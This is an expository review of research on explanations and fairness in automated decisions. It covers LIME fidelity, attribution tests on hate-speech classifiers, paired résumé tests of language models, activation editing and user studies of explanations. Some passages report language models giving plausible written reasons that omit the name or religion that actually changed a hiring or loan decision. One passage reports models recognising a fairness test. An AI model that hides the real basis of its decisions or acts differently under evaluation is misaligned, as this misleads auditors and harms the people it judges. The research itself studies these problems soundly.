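Some tools explain a complex model by approximating it. LIME, a common one, generates data for hypothetical people similar to the person in question and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula to those predictions and reports the formula's weights as the explanation. How accurate the explanation is depends on how closely the formula matches the model's predictions, which researchers call fidelity.

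Fidelity can differ between groups. If a simple formula agrees with the model for 95% of 900 majority applicants and 70% of 100 minority applicants, it agrees for 92.5% overall, which looks good. But 30 of the minority applicants would get an explanation of a decision the model did not make. Deck et al. report that both Balagopalan et al. and Dai et al. regard such differences as a form of unfairness in itself.

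Unequal fidelity also makes other evidence harder to interpret. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group and are both approved. The explanations show debt counting more heavily against one and income counting more in favour of the other. They treat this as a sign that the model reasons differently about the two groups. They may be right, but explanations that fit one group poorly could produce the same pattern, so an auditor would have to measure fidelity for each group before drawing that conclusion.

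Ferrara points out that different explanation methods can disagree about the same model. The correct explanation is usually unknown, so it is hard to know which method to trust. One way to address this is to check the explanations against a direct measurement of how the model behaves.

### A test on hate-speech detectors

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, did this with models that classify online comments as toxic or not. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task, and prompted three newer ones, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, without training them. The comments came from two public datasets and contained words for a race, gender or religion.

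For each comment, the researchers replaced the words for one group with words for another and measured how much the model's predicted probability changed, which they called individual unfairness. They then applied 16 variants of explanation methods, which score each word in a comment by its influence. If the explanations work, comments in which the group words score highly should also have the most individual unfairness.

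The table shows the correlation between the two for race in one of the datasets. "Size only" means the method ignores whether a word pushed the prediction towards "toxic" or away from it.

| Method | How it scores a word | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | Removes the word and measures the change | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | Uses the weight the model places on the word | 0.62 | 0.14 |
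| Gradient, size only | Measures sensitivity to small changes in the word's numerical form | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, averaged with direction | The same, but positive and negative effects can cancel | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | Estimates Shapley values | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect biased predictions effectively. The evidence for BERT is fairly strong. For Qwen3-4B, even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, but the method was still useful for sorting comments. Swapping the group words changed the prediction by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the half of the comments where those words had the highest gradient scores, and by 0.1 points in the other half.

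Some of the agreement is built into the test, because occlusion removes the group words and the unfairness measure replaces them. The results still show how much the choice of method matters. General measures of an explanation's accuracy were a poor guide to this choice, since the method that scored best on them for BERT had a correlation of only 0.40 with unfairness.

The second experiment tested whether explanations could be used to pick the fairest of several versions of a model. The researchers compared seven versions of each older model and four of each newer one. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on a few hundred other comments, which also often takes fewer resources. Neither explanations nor direct measurements on this smaller sample did better than chance at predicting which versions had the smallest gaps in accuracy or error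 rates between groups.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained models with a penalty for relying on group words. This often helped, but not on every measure. For example, BERT missed different shares of the toxic comments that mentioned Black people and those that mentioned white people. One method cut this gap from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell by one point. But the gap in false alarms rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version selected to keep it small.

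In a small test, six human auditors looked at 48 comments that the models had classified correctly, along with explanations from several methods, and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and measured unfairness was 0.43 for size-only occlusion, 0.40 for attention, and only 0.12 for a variant of the gradient approach, which the auditors found easiest to interpret. The auditors did not rate bias without an explanation, so the test cannot show how much the explanations helped.

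The study covers a favourable case, because the protected characteristic appears in the text as a word that researchers can list and replace. There is no such word when a hiring model disadvantages women through gaps in employment. The models tested were also small. The researchers left out models that reason in text before answering, because those models' predictions depended mainly on the reasoning text rather than on the comment.

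### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles on explanations and fairness and found seven recurring claims, many of which were vague about the kind of fairness involved.

| Claim: explanations... | An objection in the survey |
|---|---|
| help achieve fairness in general | A transparent model can still be unfair |
| let people report whether a model is fair | A protected characteristic can have low importance while its proxies matter |
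| reveal the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about causes and about what is fair |
| help reduce unfairness | Removing patterns specific to a group can make a model worse for that group |
| inform people's judgement of fairness | Auditors concerned with outcomes may not need explanations |
| make people see a model as fairer | Understanding a biased result can make it seem less fair |
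| let people apply their own idea of fairness | Misleading explanations can lead people to reject correct advice |

The survey's most useful point for auditors is that low importance for a protected characteristic is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal selection rates. Rates can still differ when importance is low, because other inputs can act as proxies for the characteristic. And when groups differ on the other inputs, a model may have to use the characteristic to make the rates equal.

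The hate-speech study supports this, since the importance of group words did not predict gaps between groups. It also qualifies the survey's pessimistic conclusion, because explanations did help to find individual predictions that depended on a group word, and training with them reduced some disparities. Both results concern direct use of a protected characteristic, where attributions are most likely to work.

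Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications, go further than Deck and colleagues. They argue that explanations added after training can never certify that a model reasons fairly, because certification requires causal assumptions that cannot come from data alone. Their argument is convincing for proxies and other indirect effects, but less so for direct use, which an auditor with access to the model can test by changing one input, as the reporters did in Rotterdam.

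Access also matters because, as Deck and colleagues warn, an owner who controls an explanation can make a model look fairer than it is.

### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using complex models for important decisions, as she argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Deck and colleagues, she argues that explanations that treat a model as a black box are unfaithful to it and reveal little about how it reaches a decision.

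The case against explanation methods is strongest for approximations like LIME. If a simple formula agreed with the complex model in every case, the organisation could use the formula instead. If it disagrees in some cases, some people get a wrong explanation. With a scorecard or a short list of rules, the reader has the model itself, so nobody has to measure how faithful an explanation is or choose between conflicting methods. An organisation that prefers a complex model should therefore have to show that it is accurate enough to justify giving up a model people can read. In some tasks it may be, and a less accurate model can also harm the people it misjudges.

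A model that is simple enough to read can still have a disparate impact. Anyone could follow DUO's points table without explanation software, but the disparity was discovered only from the results.

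## Do language models state the reasons that moved their decisions about people?

DUO's points table was the whole rule, so a reader could apply it to any student. Some employers now screen applicants with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It can read a résumé and write a few sentences on why the applicant should or should not get an interview. These explanations are much easier to read than 500 decision trees, but they help detect discrimination only if they mention the facts that changed the decision.

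### Why a written reason is not a rule

The call centre's scorecard produces the company's decisions, so if a reader adds up an applicant's points and gets a different result from the company, one of them has made a mistake. A language model's reasons aren't tied to its decisions in this way. The model generates text one piece at a time, calculating each piece from the prompt and the text so far. This calculation produces both the decision and the reasons, but nothing ensures that the reasons describe how the model calculated the decision.

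If a model writes its decision first, the reasons it writes afterward cannot have influenced that decision. Many systems therefore have the model write its reasoning first (a "chain of thought"). The decision can then depend on the reasoning, but an applicant's name may have affected which reasons the model wrote. A written reason also covers only one case. If the model cites "strong retail experience," the next applicant still can't know from that how much experience is enough.

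Turpin and co-authors raised the issue in 2023 with questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their results: models often gave a stereotyped answer and justified it without mentioning the feature that had influenced it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used 30 questions of this type to compare each fact's actual effect on the answer with the effect the explanation implied. The explanations consistently left out people's identity, regardless of how much it had affected the answer.

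### Changing only the name

Researchers have long tested human employers by sending them matched applications under different names. The test for a language model works the same way, with an extra step for the reasons:

1. Make two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, or in another sign of group membership such as pronouns.
2. Ask the model for a decision and reasons on each copy separately.
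3. Repeat this with many résumés, and count how often the decision changes in each direction.
4. Check whether the reasons in the changed pairs mention the characteristic.

The gap between the groups is:

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *b* is the number in which only the first group's copy gets an interview, and *c* is the number in which only the second group's copy does. Suppose the call centre tests a model on 1,000 résumés, each with a woman's name and a man's name:

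| Who gets an interview | Pairs | Typical reason on the woman's copy | Typical reason on the man's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 400 | Strong customer-service record | Strong customer-service record |
| Neither | 520 | Too little relevant experience | Too little relevant experience |
| Only the woman | 55 | Shop work is good preparation for phone work | Shop work, but no phone work |
| Only the man | 25 | Shop work, but no phone work | Shop work is good preparation for phone work |

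The model treated shop work favorably more often for women than for men, so it would interview 45.5% of the women and 42.5% of the men, a gap of 3 percentage points. Someone who read the reasons one at a time would not notice this difference, because a sensible recruiter might give any of the reasons in the table.

A single changed decision proves little, because these systems can be inconsistent. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), a test of two recruitment products, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently from one attempt to the next. Random variation should change decisions equally often in both directions. If it had caused all 80 changes in the table, a split as uneven as 55 to 25 would occur about once in a thousand tests.

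The impact ratio for men is 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule. The result is still evidence of disparate treatment, because only the indication of sex differed within each pair. Like other tests that change only a protected characteristic, this one would not detect the disparate impact of a facially neutral rule, such as rejecting everyone with a long gap in employment.

### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

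Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran paired tests with real IT résumés. They used commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and, in one condition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and four models whose internals researchers can inspect (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B). Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

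With short, simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. For the commercial models, the racial gap depended on the combination:

| Prompt | Form of answer | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Close to zero |
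| With details about Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| With details about Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| With details about Meta and an instruction to accept only the top 10% | Reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

Across all the models, gaps reached 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that this language does not explain their direction.

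Karvonen and Marks then examined the commercial models' written reasoning in the conditions with significant gaps. They used a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was specially trained to reason before it answers. It selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision changed for 63 résumés. They found no acknowledgment of a demographic factor in its reasoning for any of those 63.

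One of the 63 résumés belonged to someone with about twenty years of mostly military IT work. The texts for the versions named Tamika Williams and Todd Baker both praised the experience and listed the military background and the résumé's format as concerns. The text for Williams described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. The text for Baker cited the same background, along with a lack of work at modern technology companies, as the reason he was not in the top tier.

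Karvonen and Marks also found that removing names from résumés would not prevent racial bias. When they replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

### Editing what the model represents

If written reasons omit race and sex, researchers can look for them inside the model. As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks ran the four open models on artificial descriptions of people from two groups, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction along which the model's activations differ between the groups. While the model screened résumés, they then moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups:

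new activations = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*) *u*

Here *v* is the vector of original activations, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, *v* · *u* is how far the activations lie along that direction, and *m* is the midpoint. They did this for both race and sex.

The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the test with college affiliations. This is good evidence that the models' representations of race and sex had been affecting the decisions. However, the evidence on written reasons comes from different models, because the researchers could edit only the open models and reported on the reasoning of the commercial ones.

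As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing even a 15-point gap by raising the lower group's acceptance rate would add only 7.5 points to the average. The edit must therefore also have made this model more lenient in general.

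### Searching for factors nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks knew which characteristics to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. In their procedure, one language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes facts that might affect decisions. It then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises a proposed fact and one that removes it. The researchers report a fact as an unmentioned bias if it meets two conditions:

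- Decisions change significantly more often in one direction than in the other, after a correction for the number of facts tested.
- The reasoning cites the fact in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. These are some of the effects they found:

| Model | Decision | What helped the applicant | Effect in percentage points |
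|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Hiring | Being a woman | 5.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Hiring | Speaking Spanish | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loan | Writing formally | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan | Belonging to a minority religion | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | University admission | Being a woman | 2.7 |

In one of the loan pairs, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, but neither of the model's explanations cited religion. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one explanation and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

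To check that the procedure works, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain facts, either secretly or openly. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and flagged none of the 40 open ones. The individual effects in the table are less certain than the overall pattern, since about a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. But the effects of sex and race all favoured women and minority groups.

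Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect and leave it to others to decide which effects are wrong. An employer might have a good reason to value Spanish, although the job description in the test did not ask for it, but religion should not affect a loan decision.

### What tests of 2026 models cover

Two studies of newer models found small gaps or none, but neither examined written reasons. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications with distinctively Black or white names. The models had to answer with one word. The results for six of them were:

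| Model | Year of release | Gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.60 points in favour of Black names |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 0.67 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | No significant gap |

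Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect of a candidate's place in the list was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. They used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision and mostly disabled reasoning, so the models could still treat groups slightly differently or behave differently in ordinary use.

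In the same study, models given four identical applications side by side under different names ranked them equal every time. When the researchers asked afterwards what the request was for, the models' answers usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, only 2% of the answers described it that way. A vendor's demonstration that a model ranks identical résumés equally is therefore weak evidence about how it treats real applicants.

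Part of the tendency to favour women and Black candidates seems to come from the later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after this stage. They found that the later training made both advantages about five times as large and more than doubled a penalty against disabled candidates.

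The direction also does not hold for every kind of output. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimated salaries for matched applications. Their estimates were 1% to 3% higher for men on average, partly because of stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had added along with the names. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that, in real hiring, one vendor's algorithms had an adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants for some positions.

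### When written reasons are informative

Written reasons can still tell a reader a good deal about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as diagnosing heart disease and predicting who will leave a job. Other models then had to predict each model's answer on a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first one. The measure was:

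gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% would be a gain of a third. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, so they contained some information specific to that model.

This result is compatible with the hidden gaps in hiring. In the invented test, changing the name changed the decision in only 80 of 1,000 pairs. Reasons that accurately described how the model weighs experience would help an observer predict most decisions, even if they omitted the effect of sex on the rest.

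Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. When the task was to predict people's incomes, however, explanations were no more likely to mislead about race or sex than about other facts.

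The cases may differ in how the information reaches the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, put hints about the answer into quiz questions for three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. When the hint was a pattern of marks or a line of metadata, further attempts made little difference. A patient's stated age is like the professor's opinion, because it is given openly and a model can treat it as relevant, while a name that only suggests someone's race is closer to the marks. This comparison is an inference, since the study did not test decisions about people.

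Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They found that a hint could influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The name on Todd Baker's résumé may have worked in the same way, by leading the model to describe his experience more harshly and then reject him because of that description. An incomplete explanation of this kind is as unhelpful as a false one to someone checking for discrimination.

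The type of task may also matter. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning reveals more when a model needs it to reach an answer, as in a hard calculation, than in résumé screening, where plausible reasons for either decision are easy to produce. Medical cases don't fit clearly into either group. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding demographic details to clinical cases changed 20.3% of answers, and some explanations contained unsupported demographic reasoning that a reader could spot. But demographic facts can be medically relevant, so not every changed answer was an error.

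Models also differ in how often they mention such facts. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, Grok's reasoning sometimes counted diversity in an applicant's favour, and a reader could recognise this as a use of race without running a paired test. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted demographic facts and called them irrelevant, yet in the paired test it approved women's applications 2.1 percentage points more often than men's.

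## How well do people judge a rule by intuition?

A reader who sees that a language model counted diversity in an applicant's favour still has to decide whether that is acceptable, even if the explanation is complete and accurate. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually decide this by intuition, judging whether a rule is justified by whether its relationships make sense to them. People who call for explainable models seldom acknowledge that they rely on this step. Selbst and Barocas think intuition is powerful but works much better for some relationships than for others.

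### Wrong relationships and strange ones

The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a model that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because they watched their breathing and came to hospital sooner, and staff who considered them high-risk treated them faster. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely wait might have delayed the care that kept these patients alive.

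Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see the problem. A standard accuracy test might have missed it, because the relationship would also hold for other patients treated the same way. Caruana and colleagues concluded that models should be simple enough for experts to check against what they know.

Selbst and Barocas then ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. A doctor would have no obvious reason to expect a link with pneumonia and no good reason to rule one out. Perhaps people who have had skin cancer see doctors more often, but that is only a guess.

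They discuss three more examples from other writers:

| Relationship in the model | How it looks to a reader | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia | Plainly wrong | Asthma makes breathing harder, and better care explains the pattern |
| Skin cancer affects the predicted risk (imagined) | Strange | No familiar link, but no reason to exclude one |
| Snow in a photograph means the animal is a wolf, not a husky | Plainly wrong | Snow is not part of a wolf |
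| Musical taste predicts performance at work (imagined) | Strange | Something unknown might affect both |
| Installing a different web browser predicts staying in a job | Strange | Several explanations are possible, and none is obvious |

In the two plainly wrong cases, readers recognise the input, know something about it, and can think of a plausible explanation for the mistake. For example, wolves often live in snowy places, so photographs of them often contain snow. In the strange cases, readers understand the input equally well but can't think of such an explanation.

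A convincing story can also be false. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing about the wolves and huskies, they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow until they checked the original paper; the opposite story would have sounded just as convincing to them.

### What to do with a strange relationship

People who rely on intuition need a default for strange cases. Selbst and Barocas find one default in the technical examples and the opposite default in legal writing.

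The asthma and wolf examples suggest keeping a relationship unless it is obviously flawed. The legal scholars Pauline Kim, James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would instead discard it unless someone can explain it sensibly. In the music example, Grimmelmann and Westreich suppose that musical taste is related to both job performance and a protected characteristic. If nobody can say why taste predicts performance, they would presume that the model is using taste as a stand-in for the protected characteristic, and the employer would have to show otherwise. Kim would make it unlawful to use a model that has a disparate impact and relies on a relationship nobody can explain.

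To compare the errors, suppose a bank's model relies on 100 relationships. Sixty are sound, meaning that they will hold for new applicants and do not merely stand in for a protected characteristic. The other 40 are faulty. The bank's staff do not know which are which, so they sort them by intuition:

| How it looks to staff | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 35 | 10 |
| Strange | 20 | 20 |
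| Obviously wrong | 5 | 10 |

If the bank keeps the strange relationships, it ends up with 30 faulty ones and loses 5 sound ones. If it discards them, it ends up with only 10 faulty ones but loses 25 sound ones. Either way it makes 35 mistakes, so the better choice depends on which kind does more damage. The bank should discard a strange relationship if:

*p* × harm of keeping a faulty one > (1 − *p*) × benefit of keeping a sound one

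In this example, the chance *p* that a strange relationship is faulty is one half. Neither default helps with the ten faulty relationships that look sensible or the five sound ones that look obviously wrong.

Selbst and Barocas object that the legal scholars judge whether a relationship is legitimate by whether they can tell a story that explains it. For example, an unknown trait might affect both musical taste and job performance, making the relationship between them odd but legitimate.

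The legal default is also stricter about each input than about the model as a whole. American employment law requires a selection test to have a "manifest relationship" to the job. A model could meet this requirement by accurately predicting something that matters for the job, even if no individual input has an obvious connection to it. Some regulators have nevertheless looked at individual inputs. The Federal Reserve, for example, has advised lenders to use characteristics that have a "nexus" with creditworthiness.

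The case for discarding a relationship that no one can sensibly explain is strongest when an outcome test has already found a disparity. A faulty relationship then harms a protected group, and the company is usually in the best position to investigate it. The case is weaker in situations like the skin cancer example, where dropping a sound predictor could mean missing patients who need care. But a company that must give a sensible explanation also has a strong incentive to invent one, so the explanation should carry little weight until someone tests it.

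### Useful knowledge and invented stories

Intuition draws on knowledge that a model lacks. The pneumonia model had only the records it was trained on, while a doctor also knows how hospitals treat asthma patients. Social scientists routinely use such knowledge when they ask whether a measure has "face validity", meaning that it appears to measure what it is supposed to. They trust a model less, or at least examine it more closely, if it relies heavily on seemingly irrelevant facts.

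Intuition can also suggest explanations to test. An executive at the company behind the browser finding said that people who install their own browser are informed consumers who make active choices. They may also be younger, and age may be related to how long people stay. Among employees of the same age, the link between browser and length of service should mostly disappear if age explains the pattern, but remain if active choice does. The executive's explanation sounds reasonable, but on its own it is not evidence for either one.

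People find it hard to accept that they don't know why a rule works. Selbst and Barocas cite research on the "narrative fallacy", the tendency to accept a coherent story as an explanation. It can lead people to reject a sound model because it is unfamiliar, or to accept a false finding because it fits what they already believe. Tools that let people change a model's inputs and watch the score may encourage this fallacy. After a few tries, a user may settle on the simplest rule that fits and wrongly conclude that two or three inputs matter most and always push the score in the same direction.

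This weakness is a particular problem for machine learning, because organisations often use it to find patterns people would not think of. Requiring rules to rely on causal relationships would not solve this, because the causes of human behaviour can be as hard to make sense of as correlations.

### Which inputs people call fair

People may call an input unfair for reasons other than discrimination. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about a program that helps judges in Broward County, Florida, decide whom to release on bail. They asked about ten kinds of information that COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, collects. The table shows the answers of the 196 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The other 380, whom a survey company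 recruited to resemble the American population, ranked the inputs similarly but agreed with each other less.

| Information about the defendant | Called it fair to use | Called it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
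| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

A majority considered half of these inputs unfair, although none of them names a protected characteristic. When participants in a pilot survey chose their reasons from a list, they included relevance in 74% of answers, far more often than any reason connected with discrimination.

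The main survey also asked participants to rate each input on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, private or under the defendant's control. Using only these ratings, a simple statistical model could predict with about 88% accuracy whether a person would call an input fair. This suggests that people reason in similar ways but disagree about the facts. They disagreed most about whether using an input would harm protected groups and whether belonging to such a group could cause the input. Agreement on these two questions was below 0.2 on a scale from 0 (evenly spread answers) to 1 (complete agreement). Neither property significantly improved the predictions.

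An outcome test can help measure whether an input harms a protected group. Participants had no such measurements and seem to have given the issue little weight. In the two-towns example, most people would probably approve of using unbroken employment as an input because it seems relevant to a job, although it accounted for most of the gap.

### Feeling, detecting and deciding

Experiments on explanations and fairness measure three things that are easy to confuse:

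- **Feeling** that a model is unfair, usually measured with a rating.
- **Detecting** unfairness, which means giving worse ratings to unfair models or decisions than to fair ones. Someone who distrusts every model will be right about the unfair ones without having detected anything.
- **Deciding** more fairly with the model's help, measured by the results for each group.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested the first two. They recruited 160 Mechanical Turk workers and showed them predictions about whether defendants in Broward County would reoffend. Race was an input to the model. For half of the participants, the researchers had processed the training data to reduce its influence, which changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Each participant read one of four styles of explanation:

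| Style | What it described |
|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each fact counts in the model |
| Demographic | What share of past defendants with each characteristic had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's facts would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | How often identical or similar past defendants had the predicted outcome |

Participants rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. Two of the six were for defendants whose prediction from the unprocessed model reversed when only their race was changed. Dodge and colleagues call this disparate impact, but it is closer to disparate treatment because the model used race as an input.

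On average, participants gave lower ratings to the unprocessed model and to the predictions that depended on race, so they did detect actual differences. The two styles that explained a single case, sensitivity and case-based, revealed differences between cases better than the two that described the model in general.

The result depended on what participants already believed about using race. In the sensitivity explanation, participants could read that a defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white. This lowered the ratings given by participants who thought it unfair to consider race, but the 33% who thought it fair or had no view did not rate the unprocessed model any lower.

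The experiment also made the problem easier to find than it would normally be. Race reversed the prediction for only 23 of 1,015 defendants, but the researchers included two such cases in each set of six. Someone who read six randomly chosen cases would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one.

### Explanations that persuade people to follow a biased model

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked participants to make decisions with a model's help, which Dodge and colleagues had not done. The 350 participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, using a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. For each set of ten applicants, the model predicted repayment for three of five men and two of five women, an impact ratio of 0.67.

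Some participants saw each applicant's sex. Others saw which college the applicant had attended, and the model penalized applicants from women's colleges. Some participants also received an explanation in the form of a chart showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. The table compares these participants with those who received only the prediction.

| Effect of adding explanations | Sex shown | College shown |
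|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, out of 5 | Fell by 0.89 | No significant change |
| Women accepted | Fell by 13 points | Fell by 7 points |
| Men accepted | No significant change | No significant change |
| Impact ratio for women | Fell by 0.13 | Fell by 0.10 |

When the chart showed that the model used sex as a factor, participants thought the model was less fair but accepted fewer women. When the model's bias came from how it treated women's colleges, the chart did not make participants more suspicious, and they again accepted fewer women. Even so, participants in every condition made fairer decisions than the model did alone.

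Participants' written comments help explain the result for colleges. Without the chart, participants relied on their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With the chart, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college" and that a mixed college was a good one. The researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings, so these participants seem to have mistaken the model's bias for a real difference in quality. Selbst and Barocas warn about this kind of invented story, which here was based on the explanation itself.

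The researchers counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the model, so some of the fall in women's acceptances may come from people who were unsure. Explanations appeared to raise accuracy slightly, but the researchers had built the link between sex and repayment into the data, so following the biased model partly counted as being accurate.

After the first ten applicants, all participants learned that the model had accepted women at less than four-fifths of the rate for men. Some also learned which colleges had mostly female students. Among participants who had the chart and saw colleges, those who received both facts then accepted 10 percentage points more women, and their impact ratio rose by 0.16. Participants who received both facts but not the chart rated the model as less fair, but their impact ratio did not change significantly.

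Participants did better when they also received the result of an outcome test and information about who attends which college, neither of which could be read from the chart. Together, these facts mostly offset the harm the chart had done. Participants with the chart and both facts had about the same impact ratio as participants who had received neither the chart nor the facts.

According to Goyal and colleagues, Xinru Wang and co-authors found in a 2023 study of bidding for rental housing that explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions, even after they could no longer see the model's predictions or explanations.

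### Fairer results without better judgement

Explanations can also make results more equal without helping people to spot mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher, and paid them a small bonus for each correct answer. A model recommended an answer for each biography, and eight of its 14 recommendations were correct. The other six fitted a gender stereotype, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

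All participants got the same recommendations. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words related to the work, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two real models that used different words but gave the same recommendations for these 14 people.

| | No explanation | Work-related words | Gendered words |
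|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rating of the model's fairness, out of 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between men and women in professors taken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The large difference in ratings shows how much people's sense of fairness depends on the words they see. The questions were about the model's procedure, so it was reasonable for people to rate the models differently. But the ratings did not reflect the bias in the recommendations, which was the same in both cases.

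People acted on these feelings. Those who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that overrides were 4.5 percentage points more likely when the highlights were gendered than when they were work-related. But people who overrode more recommendations rejected both correct and incorrect ones, in about the same proportion.

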